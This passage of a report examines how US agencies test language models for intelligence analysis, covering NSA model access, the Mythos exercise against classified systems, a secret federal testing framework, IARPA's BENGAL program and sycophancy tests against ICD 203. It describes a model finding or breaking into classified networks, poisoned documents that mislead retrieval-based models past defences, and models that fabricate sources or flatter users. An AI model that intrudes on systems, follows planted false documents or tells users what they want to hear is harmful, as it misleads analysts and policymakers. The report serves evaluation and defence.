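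These are mostly operational uses, which an officer from Cyber Command is likely to care about most. The Decoder does not mention whether the task force also considers analysis. The task force has no publicly known findings, so it is unclear which models it has examined or whether "safely" covers anything beyond network security.

### What "access to all the models" could mean

On 27 August 2026, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that the agency was talking to leading developers because it wanted "access to all the models". He did not name the companies or the models the NSA already uses, and he did not confirm that any developer had given it an unreleased model, according to ExecutiveGov (2026), which relied on a report by Nextgov/FCW. Kosiba also said that people would always have to "double-, triple-check" how the agency uses the technology and what the models produce. He said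 these checks were meant to ensure compliance with the law, but some model errors, such as an invented quotation from a foreign admiral, would usually be legal.

"Access" could mean several different arrangements, and each gives evaluators different things to inspect:

| Arrangement | What evaluators can inspect | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| The company hosts the model and the agency sends it questions | Answers to test questions | No view of the weights; hard to confirm which version answered; secrets are off limits unless the company's facility has approval for them |
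| The agency runs a copy on government-controlled computers | Answers about real classified reports, logs, network traffic and the files' fingerprints | The supplier may keep the weights locked |
| A developer lends the model for testing, perhaps before release | Abilities and behaviour, sometimes with reduced safeguards | Little time; the finished product may differ |

An agency has the best chance of vetting Lantern for its analysts if the government hosts a copy. The agency could compare Lantern's summaries with the secret reports and repeat the test on the same version months later. If the supplier gave engineers access to the weights, they could also look for backdoors.

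Evaluators could, however, test for sycophancy and fabrication without the weights, by running a company-hosted model on a collection of public reports. Such a trial would cost little and could rule out a poor model before anyone installed it on a classified network. Good results would be weaker evidence than bad ones, because secret reports may be more fragmentary or contain more jargon.

ExecutiveGov mentions another possibility, that the NSA uses a model to test the security of classified networks. In that case, the engineers would be using the model as one of their tools for inspecting the network.

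### The Mythos exercise

Intelligence agencies worked with Anthropic on an exercise of this kind in 2026. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia mentioned it at a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June. He said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, and attributed the information to Rudd. Later that month, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more limited account:

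| | Warner | The unnamed official |
|---|---|---|
| What Mythos did | Broke in | Identified vulnerabilities |
| Which systems | Almost all classified systems | Highly sensitive and secure government systems, number not given |
| How long it took | Hours | Hours to identify certain vulnerabilities, which does not mean it could exploit them in that time |

Exploiting a vulnerability takes much more than finding it. Suppose a model analyzes the code of a login program and finds a vulnerability, which is that the program does not check the length of a password. To exploit it, the model has to write an input that takes control of the program, reach the program over the network and get past any other defences. Some vulnerabilities cannot be exploited because they are in programs that an intruder could never reach.

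The official said only that finding the flaws within hours did not imply exploiting them within hours, which leaves open whether Mythos exploited them. Warner may have shortened what Rudd told him, or the official may have described only part of the exercise. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press, so the public cannot resolve the discrepancy. The official gave a more precise account of what the model did but was anonymous, while Warner spoke openly and named his source.

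Neither account describes how the agencies set up the exercise. A model that starts with the source code and a valid account has a much easier task than one that starts outside the network. Both accounts also omit the number of false alarms, which matters because engineers have to check each reported flaw.

The exercise was part of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic initiative to secure the world's critical software, and was meant to find weaknesses in the networks. The results are some evidence of Mythos's usefulness for cyber work, but almost none of its fitness for analysis. The exercise might also have shown whether the model stayed within the limits its operators set, which matters for any agent, but neither account mentions this.

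The NSA may also use Mythos for other purposes. RedState relays a claim that the agency got around the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic to use the model. The day after Warner spoke, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers to comply. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives objected, writing that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they were right, agencies would have reason to test their networks with several companies' models.

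Finding flaws also creates work for the people who must fix them. On 17 November 2026, the NSA's classified network, NSANet, went down. According to Soha's *Mạng tuyệt mật của Mỹ bất ngờ tê liệt*, a Vietnamese article that draws on CNN, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said some systems had failed to restart after engineers patched serious flaws in PHP, a programming language widely used for websites. AI tools had reportedly helped researchers discover those flaws. Officials said they had no evidence of a cyberattack, and no public information connects the flaws with the Mythos exercise.

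### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order that governs the testing of hacking ability on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could bring their models to the government. In outline, the process works like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
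2. Officials use the benchmark to measure the model's ability to hack.
3. The NSA director decides whether it meets the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
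5. The developer and the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The White House text counts the 30 days from the planned release to trusted partners, which might come weeks before the public can use the model. News reports often describe the 30 days as a review before public release. The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval, so a developer can decline to take part.

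A benchmark score depends on choices that the public can't see, such as how many attempts testers allow. A model that succeeds at a hacking task in 20 per cent of its attempts will probably fail if it gets only one, but it has about an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Real attackers can usually try many times, which is a good argument for allowing several attempts, but the number allowed could decide whether a model crosses the threshold.

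An agency that wants to buy Lantern would learn from a "covered" label only how well the model hacks, because the order provides only for a benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities."

The NSA is also in an unusual position because it judges models for the government, wants to use them itself, and attacks foreign networks with whatever tools work best. The order gives developers some protection by making the government's access to their models subject to "use" and nondisclosure requirements and intellectual property rules. A developer could presumably ask the NSA to promise to use an unreleased model only for testing, but it is not publicly known whether any has.

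### A framework nobody outside can read

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and sent joint comments. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, which cites Politico, the companies persuaded the White House not to interfere with A/B testing, in which a developer compares two versions of a model during development. At the end of August, Kosiba did not say whether early access was fully running or any company had used it.

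In August, the White House also told leading developers that the program would exclude open-weight models, although the order does not exempt them. A practical argument for the exclusion is that anyone can download an open-weight model after its release, so the NSA can test it without an agreement. But early access would still help the government prepare, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public. Campus Technology argues that the exclusion will become harder to defend if open models approach the hacking ability of closed ones. Because of the exclusion, an agency choosing an open-weight model can't expect to learn even how well the model hacks from a government designation.

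Five Democratic senators, including Warner, wrote to senior officials on the day the White House announced that the framework was ready. They wanted a public framework with a technical basis. They asked how officials would classify a model as a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push businesses and governments towards Chinese ones. The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. It is unclear whether they received one.

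The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). By then, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over it. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported allegations that the administration could be using the framework to hide manipulation and corruption, along with criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy. The public record does not show that officials have misused the framework.

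Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy. The writer argues that officials have no mature method to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. He thinks the real purpose is to give the government a head start on new abilities that could be valuable for attack and defence, and that it would want to keep private anyway.

This is persuasive as long as the process only informs the government, but weaker if officials use the results to influence who gets a model and when. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) argues that they had begun doing so before the framework was finished. She cites a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order and a two-week restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to organisations chosen by unpublished criteria. She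 accepts that the government should review powerful models before release, but wants it to publish the threshold and keep only its methods secret. Export rules have long worked this way. For example, the government published the length of encryption key that brought a product under control, but not how it assessed such products.

The NSA director both sets the threshold and applies it. To address this, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) recommends that government-funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centers have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers because their contracts limit outside work. They could question details such as the number of attempts a model gets. However, several of them depend on the Defense Department, which includes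 the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA.

### Classified testing at the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI (now CAISSI), signed its own first two agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 it added new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that replaced earlier arrangements. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the center can test these companies' models in classified environments. That lets evaluators ask about secret subjects without exposing their questions to the public. Edwards explains that specialists from other agencies can join through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. The center can also test models again after release.

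Most of this testing concerns dangerous abilities, but Microsoft's agreement may cover more. The company said that it and government scientists would test its systems "in ways that probe unexpected behaviours" and build shared datasets for these tests, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. These behaviours could include fabrication or sycophancy, though the company mentioned neither. The datasets are not known to be public.

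A week before CAISI announced its new agreements, the Pentagon announced deals with seven AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks. Reuters does not report that either set of agreements was a condition of the other, and a company might have a deal for classified deployment whether or not CAISI had finished testing the model it was supplying.

The center's work has since become harder to track. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published on 8 November, found that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Congress had started asking in August why the center's reports on AI systems no longer appeared. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress findings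 to please the industry. Others think a closer link to the president could bring more money to the center, which receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

On 3 December 2026, the administration and six companies set dates for a separate voluntary accord that relies more on outside auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models. They also agreed to announce a process to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. CNA's summary of the White House's statement does not mention whether the intelligence agencies that buy these models will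 see the auditors' findings.

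## BENGAL: IARPA's work on the faults of language models

BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) is IARPA's two-year research program on the weaknesses of language models. TrojAI looked for deliberately planted backdoors, whereas BENGAL also covers mistakes that models make when no adversary is involved, including fabrication.

### From a request for information to five teams

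IARPA began by issuing a request for information, *Characterizing Large Language Model Biases, Threats and Vulnerabilities RFI* (2023), on 31 July 2023. The agency asked for established ways to describe threats to "the safe use of large language models (LLMs) by intelligence analysts". It also asked how people identify and reduce these threats, and how to measure confidence in a model's answers, according to Nextgov's *IARPA grapples with threats posed by generative AI* (2023). The questions covered both "white box" models, which engineers can examine from the inside, and "black box" models, which they can only query.

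A technical description followed in October 2023 and a call for proposals in November. Tim McKinnon, the program manager at the time, presented the plan to possible bidders. McKinnon's *BENGAL Program Overview* (2023) describes BENGAL as a "super seedling", a short program that explores an area of interest instead of solving one defined problem. Each team could receive up to $4 million. The goal was to take an idea "from disbelief to doubt", so that a sceptic would at least admit it might work. A full research program or use by agencies could come later.

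The program seems to have started late. McKinnon expected work to begin in summer 2024. That year IARPA's director, Rick Muller, said the agency had chosen its teams, and Hansen (2024) reported that the program had begun. But IARPA's current program page, *BENGAL*, gives 2026 as the start date, and IARPA has apparently not explained the difference. Bidders had to submit their proposals by February 2024, so they designed their projects around much older models than the ones agencies can buy now. The teams may have revised their plans since.

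Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California lead the five teams. Los Alamos National Laboratory tests their work independently. Steven Rieber has replaced McKinnon as manager. If the original limit still applies, the five teams could receive at most $20 million.

### What the teams are studying

IARPA planned four topic domains and now lists three. Teams can work on more than one.

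The domain on hallucinations concerns the quality of analysis. IARPA uses "hallucination" for any "ungrounded, incorrect, or misleading output", which is broader than fabrication. One remedy is to let a model write only what trusted documents support, but IARPA objected in its technical description, *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), that this also blocks good inferences.

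Suppose the analyst has one report that a navy has cancelled leave for its crews and another that fuel tankers have arrived in port. From these, Lantern generates one sentence stating that the fleet may be preparing to sail and another stating that the admiral has set the date for 4 May. Neither claim is in the reports, but the first is a reasonable inference that the analyst would want to see, while the second is made up. IARPA wants tools that remove the invented date and keep the inference. A tool that deleted every sentence without a source would remove both.

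Safe information flow is about security. IARPA asked for ways to make a model "unlearn" a sensitive document without damaging its other abilities, and ruled out simply filtering its answers. Such methods could eventually help with the problem Feldman raised, that an agency can't delete one document's influence from a fine-tuned model. IARPA also wanted ways to remove clues about a secret source from a report while keeping the report's meaning.

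The same domain covers harmless facts that become sensitive when combined. A user might ask Lantern when a submarine's repairs will finish, when its crew will complete training and when a supply ship is due. Together, the answers might reveal when the submarine will sail. IARPA also wants to detect when a model draws sensitive information out of its user.

Poisoned and imperfect sources are a problem for both security and the quality of analysis. An adversary may have planted a false article, or an honest journalist may have made a mistake. IARPA wants methods to judge how reliable a source is, infer its intentions, measure corroboration and extract reliable facts from biased material. If five websites give the same range for a missile but four of them copied the first, Lantern should treat them as one source.

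#### The missing domain

The fourth domain, bias, also concerned the quality of analysis. IARPA defined bias broadly, as anything that promotes or suppresses relevant material in a way that misleads the user. It wanted tools to measure bias, and to use models to show analysts contrasting views of an event. One suggested project would find an analyst's "blind spots" and generate the perspectives she was missing. If she assumed that a naval build-up was a bluff, Lantern might describe how the other side's planners would see it.

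IARPA's *BENGAL* (2023), the program's fact sheet, included the domain, but IARPA has dropped it from the current page. IARPA also removed a sentence requiring applications to avoid "unwarranted biases and toxic outputs", though the program's name still begins with "Bias Effects". It has given no known public reason. The change is consistent with the administration's orders against diversity programs, which led ODNI to amend ICD 505, but IARPA may also have received no strong proposals on the subject. Either way, the program lost research that was mostly about misleading analysts and covered demographic bias as one of several topics.

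### Can software scan a model for falsehoods?

In 2023, IARPA asked the teams to develop "an analog to 'virus scan' software". It repeated the phrase in its call for proposals. IARPA's *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models’ Stripes* (2023) described a tool that would probe models for "nefarious code and applications". The current page does not use the virus-scan comparison.

A basic virus scanner searches files for signatures, which are patterns that engineers have already found in malicious programs. The signature is in the file, so the scanner needs no information about the outside world. Scanning a model for a backdoor is fairly similar, because the backdoor must also be stored somewhere in the model, though TrojAI's researchers had trouble finding it.

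It works badly for fabrication. For example, the sentence "The admiral said his ships had fuel for ten days" reads the same whether he said it or Lantern invented it, and the only way to find out is to check what he said. Lantern can invent the sentence without anything in the model being damaged or altered. A statement about the fleet's fuel can even become false when the ships refuel, while the model stays the same.

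Virus scanners can also look for suspicious behaviour without a known signature, so a defender of the comparison could argue that a fabrication detector should look for warning signs too. Researchers have tried this. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes methods that examine a model's internal activity, estimate its uncertainty, or compare its claims with outside sources.

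One measure of uncertainty is entropy. Engineers ask Lantern the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning. Suppose it gives the fleet's fuel supply as ten days in five answers, 20 days in three and 30 days in two. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is:

−Σ *p* ln *p* = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

If all ten answers agreed, the entropy would be zero. A high value means Lantern may be guessing, and the engineers can calculate it without knowing the right answer. But the entropy is also zero if Lantern wrongly answers "ten days" every time.

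Researchers in BENGAL acknowledge this weakness. Columbia's project, CEDAR, includes Heng Ji and Dilek Hakkani-Tur of the University of Illinois. In *CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations* (Adams, 2026), Ji warned that overconfident hallucinations "look identical to confident correct answers, and current methods miss them". Hakkani-Tur said the team's method, which tracks how consistent a model's answers are, outperforms standard uses of entropy. But she added that no method can yet detect a model that is confidently wrong at every "temperature", the setting that controls how much its answers vary. Adams gives no figures for the team's method.

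Comparing claims with documents can catch a confidently worded mistake, provided the right document is available. It should work especially well for invented citations, because software can look up a report number and find that the report doesn't exist. It is less useful when the reports don't address the claim, contradict each other or are wrong, and it still needs a way to handle legitimate inferences that no report contains.

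The idea of a scan could also mislead officials about what a test shows. A fabrication test measures the error rate for one kind of work. Lantern might invent something in one of every 200 summaries of port reports, but in one of every 20 summaries of garbled intercepts. An official who approved it after seeing only the first figure wouldn't expect the second. Even if the rate is low, an analyst can't tell from it whether a particular summary is accurate, so the agency would also need to check individual summaries.

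### How the teams test their tools

Under the 2023 plan, each team has 12 months to show that its idea works. The team delivers preliminary software and performance reports in months 4, 7 and 10, and a final report at the end. IARPA then decides which teams get a second 12-month phase to develop a demonstration. An independent group, now Los Alamos, checks the results three times in each phase.

McKinnon wanted metrics that were easy to interpret and repeat, comparable over time and useful for improving the tool. They also had to include a measure of statistical confidence. If a detector catches 45 of 50 fabrications, its success rate is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 79 to 96 per cent. If it catches 450 of 500, the interval narrows to about 87 to 92 per cent.

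TrojAI's contests gave every team the same hidden models, but BENGAL has no shared tasks. Each team proposes its own project, metrics and targets and supplies its own data. This suits a program in which one group may study fabrication and another unlearning, but it makes the results hard to compare. A team could also choose a test that favours its method. IARPA tried to limit this by making teams explain why their targets were hard to reach and by having outsiders verify the results. Los Alamos could confirm, for example, that a detector caught 90 per cent of the fabrications in a team's data, but that wouldn't show how often it would catch them in an agency's reports.

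All the test material is unclassified. For the work on information flow, teams have to simulate a setting with secrets that only some users may see. They could invent a company and restrict some of its files to senior staff. Using unclassified material lets universities take part without exposing real intelligence, but an agency would have to repeat the tests on its own material.

IARPA's practical requirements should help agencies more directly. The tools must work on different language models and on new versions of them, which matters when suppliers update their models often. A team whose method needs access to the weights had to explain why a black-box method would not be enough. The software must also be "turn-key", so that an agency can run it with little extra work.

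### Early published research

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) name BENGAL as a funder of *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, in which they tried to build a detector of AI-written text that shows how it reaches its decisions. The most accurate detectors are neural networks whose decisions are hard to understand, while detectors based on grammar and punctuation are easier to understand but make more mistakes.

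The researchers combined the two approaches as follows:

1. They passed texts through Gemma 2, a small open-weight model from Google, and recorded its internal activity.
2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to separate this activity into a long list of features, only a few of which respond to any given piece of text.
3. A larger language model wrote a short description of each feature.
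4. To check a description, the researchers had that model use it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to 50 documents. They kept the feature only if the correlation between the predicted and real rankings was at least 0.7.
5. They trained a simple classifier on the remaining features.

The training data consisted of about 610,000 documents written by people and by 41 language models. The table gives each detector's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

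| Detector | Same kind of text as in training | New texts, COLING test | New texts, RAID test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural detector | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Grammar and punctuation | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Described features | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |

When the researchers let each detector wrongly flag 5 per cent of the human texts in the COLING test, the new one caught 89 per cent of the AI texts and the ordinary neural one caught 53 per cent. However, this version used features from the original Gemma model. When Dugan and colleagues instead took features from a copy of Gemma they had trained as a detector, the resulting detector was easier to understand but did no better on the COLING test than the copy itself.

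This work probably fits best in the domain on poisoned sources. An analyst could use such a tool to discover that a group of supposed local newspapers is machine-written, and read the descriptions to see why the tool flagged them. She would still have to check the stories for fabrications, because knowing whether AI or a person wrote an article doesn't establish whether it is true.

A second study, *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), concerns false documents in a collection that a model searches before answering. It acknowledges an IARPA contract but does not name BENGAL. BENGAL probably paid for the study, but this is an inference: the subject matches, and some of the researchers work at Carnegie Mellon, which leads one of the program's teams.

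The study showed that false documents blended with harmless text can get past several existing defences. In one set of tests, the researchers added 1,000 false documents, about 0.02 per cent of the collection. On average, GPT-5.4-mini gave the intended wrong answer 62 per cent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 55 per cent. Both are small models, and their makers have since released far more capable ones, so these figures are not estimates for current frontier models.

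The result most relevant to agencies is that a defence can make a model less accurate when there is no attack. TrustRAG, the strongest defence against the attack, removes suspicious groups of documents and those that conflict with what the model learned in training. The researchers also tested it without an attack, on questions about fictional events that the model could answer only from the documents. TrustRAG removed 91 per cent of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29 to 6 per cent. These percentages are also out of date, because the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

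The same problem could be serious in intelligence work, where important reports often contain information that no model could have learned in training. A defence that treats surprising information as unreliable might discard the first sign of an attack. Evaluators should therefore measure what a defence removes from honest reporting as well as what it blocks.

### Whether the program covers sycophancy

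IARPA does not mention sycophancy in the technical description, McKinnon's presentation or the current program page. The domain on bias came closest, because a tool that shows an analyst the views she has overlooked would do the opposite of flattering her. With that domain gone, a team could still study sycophancy as a cause of "misleading output", but no public document requires it to.

In related work, CEDAR has found that language models are more likely to agree with earlier statements in a conversation when those statements are attributed to humans, Hakkani-Tur told Adams. Her team is trying to reduce the effect by rewriting the conversation as a list of facts, or by attributing the statements to software agents instead.

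An agency could turn this finding into a test. Evaluators would give Lantern the claim that the fleet won't sail before June, along with reports that suggest otherwise. They would attribute the claim to an analyst in half the trials and to a piece of software in the other half. If Lantern agreed with the analyst much more often, it would be responding to the source instead of the evidence. To test for sycophancy in particular, the evaluators would also have to attribute the claim to the user, because deferring to people in general is not quite the same as pleasing the user.

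### What agencies could use, and when

IARPA has promised to deliver prototypes to the intelligence community, but it wrote in 2023 that how they are used "will be up to" the agencies. It is not known to have published a final report or announced that any agency has adopted a BENGAL tool. That is unsurprising so early in the program, and a classified trial could already be under way.

A good prototype could save analysts a lot of checking even if it made many mistakes. Suppose analysts produce 2,000 summaries a month with Lantern, and ten contain an invented source. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the bad summaries and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good ones would flag about 109, nine of them bad. Analysts could then check only those against their sources instead of all 2,000. But one summary with an invented source would still get through, and analysts might become less careful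 with summaries that the detector had passed.

A research program can't decide how much fabrication is acceptable for each use, so the officials who approve models would also have to set that limit and measure Lantern's rate on their own reports. They would need to vet the detector, which may be another language model with faults of its own, and find someone to maintain it after the research contract ends.

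NSPM-11 gave officials until 3 October 2026 to write standard methods for testing AI. CEDAR had started work by June 2026, so if it is following the original schedule, its first phase will end by the middle of 2027. The officials could therefore have used only early BENGAL results, if any.

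## Testing a language model against the standards for intelligence analysis

Since 2007, human analysts have worked under the written standards in ICD 203, which ICD 505 cites on analytic bias. Reviewers grade analysts' finished assessments against these standards. The standards are detailed enough for an agency to turn them into tests of a model like Lantern, but ODNI wrote them for people and the documents they publish. Reviewers who apply them to a model's drafts can find an invented source fairly easily, but they could miss sycophancy altogether.

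### The text in force

The National Intelligence University traces the standards to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, in which analysts expressed confidence in their judgments without explaining why. In 2004, Congress responded with a law requiring evaluators to assess the "tradecraft", or professional method, of intelligence products. They had to consider whether a product "properly caveat[s]" its judgments and expresses its uncertainties.

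ODNI issued ICD 203 in 2007 and replaced it in January 2015. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) is still in force and has been amended twice. The first set of amendments made the analytic ombuds, who hears complaints about slanted analysis, more independent. The other requires analysts to train in the standards every year. Neither changed the standards themselves. ODNI's archived website lists ICD 203 under a notice that intelligence policies are "under review for compliance with Executive direction", but no replacement is publicly known.

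Under the directive, analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine tradecraft standards. An analytic product should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in its main judgments;
3. distinguish intelligence information from assumptions and judgments;
4. assess plausible alternative explanations;
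5. be relevant to its readers and address the implications;
6. argue clearly and logically, and acknowledge important contrary information;
7. explain whether its judgments have changed since earlier analysis;
8. make the most accurate judgments possible, without avoiding difficult ones for fear of being wrong;
9. use maps, charts or pictures where they help.

How strictly these standards apply depends on the product's purpose, its sources and the time available. A two-line warning in a crisis doesn't need the same discussion of alternatives as a long estimate, so before grading Lantern, evaluators have to decide what kind of product it is supposed to write.

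The objectivity standard most clearly rules out sycophancy. It requires analysts to consider alternative perspectives and be alert to the influence of existing judgments. The standard on political independence also forbids analysis "shaped for" advocacy of a particular audience or policy viewpoint. This arguably covers a model that gives hawkish answers to hawkish analysts, though one could object that a model that agrees with everyone doesn't advocate any particular viewpoint.

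### Words for probability

ICD 203 assigns a range of probabilities to each of seven terms. Analysts can choose between two sets of words:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
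| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how strong the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment are. An analyst might think an attack is likely but have low confidence because only two reports support that view. To avoid confusion, a product must not combine the two in one sentence, so "we judge with high confidence that an attack is likely" breaks the rules.

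Software could check Lantern's drafts for that mistake, or for an unexplained mixture of terms from the two sets. It could also ask Lantern for a percentage and compare the answer with the word in the draft. Lantern could pass all these checks even if its estimate had no good basis.

Agencies should also measure how well human analysts follow the standards. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, says that only "a tiny percentage" of the thousands of assessments he has written and edited used the ICD 203 framework. He considers it restrictive and cumbersome, and thinks the best intelligence work is often an email or a phone call. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a model's score means little unless human analysts are scored on the same work.

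### Citing sources, and citing AI as a source

ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires an endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or part of the analysis depends on one. The note must identify who produced the source and when, and include an identifier that lets a reader find it. It should cite the most original source available in a usable form. Analysts must also describe factors that affect the source's quality, such as its access, motives or age. For intelligence reports, they must take this description from the report itself.

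These rules are useful for testing because software can check some of them. It can look up report numbers and detect that Lantern has changed "a source with indirect access" to "a reliable source", although a person may have to judge whether a smaller wording change matters.

ICD 206 covers only the types of product that agencies have put on a central list, and only when those products are distributed outside the agency. Lantern's answer therefore needs no citations until an analyst uses it in such a product. In an emergency, the agency can publish an assessment first and add the sources within 30 days, so a claim with no real source could circulate for that long before anyone had to produce the reference.

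Agencies must also keep a record of any source that might change or disappear, generally for at least a year. One of ODNI's examples is the transcript of a chat session. In 2015 this presumably meant a conversation between people, but an agency could apply the same rule to conversations with Lantern. Reviewers could then see what opinions an analyst had expressed before the model answered.

In December 2024, ODNI issued ICS 206-01, a standard on citing public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that it includes rules for citing AI-generated reporting and generative models. Pangea Research explains in a guide for open-source analysts that the standard treats an AI tool as a source, so readers need enough detail to judge how far to trust it. Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a blog post for the same audience, has a checklist that includes the model's version and settings, the origin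 of its training data, and performance measures such as precision and recall.

An analyst can't report Lantern's error rate on port reports unless an evaluator has measured it, so the rules on citation give agencies a reason to test their models. This requirement suits a program that finds aircraft in photographs better than it suits a language model, because no single accuracy figure covers translation, summarising and forecasting, and a commercial supplier may not disclose its training data.

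Chris Rasmussen, a senior adviser on open sources at ODNI, said the standard lets analysts who use a machine's judgments or scores cite them along with "how they were determined". He also warned that "you just can't outsource this out to a machine" (GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*). His colleague Jason Barrett called the standard a foundation that some people might consider incomplete. It is unclear whether the standard covers Lantern's summary of secret intercepts. A former Army intelligence officer told Federal News Network that it applies to analysis that combines all kinds of sources, but its subject is still public and commercial information.

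### Which faults breach which standards

Evaluators can match the main faults of a language model to particular standards and measure each one:

| Fault | Standard it would breach | How to test for it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Sourcing, including ICD 206 | Look up each citation and compare the source with the sentence it supports | Citations that don't exist, and real ones that don't support the sentence |
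| Overconfidence | Uncertainty | Ask for probabilities and wait for the outcomes | Brier score, and how often "very likely" events happen |
| Guesses presented as facts | Separating information from judgment | Have experts classify each sentence | Share of sentences that Lantern presents wrongly |
| Omission | Alternatives, and contrary information | Add a report that contradicts the rest | Share of drafts that mention it |
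| Sycophancy | Objectivity | Keep the evidence the same and change the user's opinion | Average shift, and rate of reversals |
| Unexplained inconsistency | Explaining changes in judgment | Repeat a question without new evidence | Share of answers that change |

A test for fabrication has to check both that sources exist and that they support the sentences citing them. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 of Lantern's citations, evaluators find six to invented reports and 45 to real reports that do not support the sentences citing them. An agency that only looked up the report numbers would catch six of the 51 faulty citations. The other 45 would probably be harder for an analyst to notice, because each leads to a real document on roughly the right subject.

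Checking sentences against documents takes time, but researchers have begun to build tests for it. RAND's *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* describes a set of claims that evaluators can check against research reports. Human experts worked with AI to make the set large enough. An intelligence agency could use a similar method on its own reports.

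Testing for omissions requires a different design because a draft can leave out important evidence without saying anything false. Evaluators could give Lantern 20 reports about the fleet, 19 suggesting an attack and one reliable report that the crews have gone on leave. They would then count how many drafts mention the leave, and vary the position of that report in case Lantern gives more weight to earlier ones. A draft should not get full marks for including a paragraph headed "alternative explanations" if that paragraph leaves out the only evidence for the alternative.

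Sycophancy is the hardest of these faults to find by reading a finished assessment. If an analyst expects a bluff, Lantern can favor her view by giving slightly more weight to whatever supports it, while still quoting real reports, using the approved words and mentioning the possibility of an attack. A reviewer who sees only that draft might reasonably give it a high grade.

### A worked test for sycophancy

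The figures in this example are invented. Evaluators give Lantern 12 reports about a naval build-up and ask how likely the fleet is to attack within 30 days. Lantern's estimate is 60 per cent. In a new conversation, they give it the same reports and question but add, writing as the user, that they think the build-up is a bluff. This time its estimate is 35 per cent.

Under ICD 203, the wording would change from "likely" to "unlikely", skipping "roughly even chance". A policymaker could then make a different decision from the same evidence.

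The evaluators can define the shift as:

Shift = *d* × (estimate after the user states a view − neutral estimate)

*d* is 1 if the user thinks the event will happen and −1 if she thinks it won't. In this example, the shift is −1 × (35 − 60), or 25 percentage points towards her view. A negative shift would mean Lantern had moved away from her view.

The evaluators also test the opposite view. When a user says he expects an attack, Lantern gives an estimate of 75 per cent, a shift of 15 points. Two analysts with the same 12 reports could therefore receive estimates 40 points apart, and each might take Lantern's estimate as independent confirmation of what he or she already believed.

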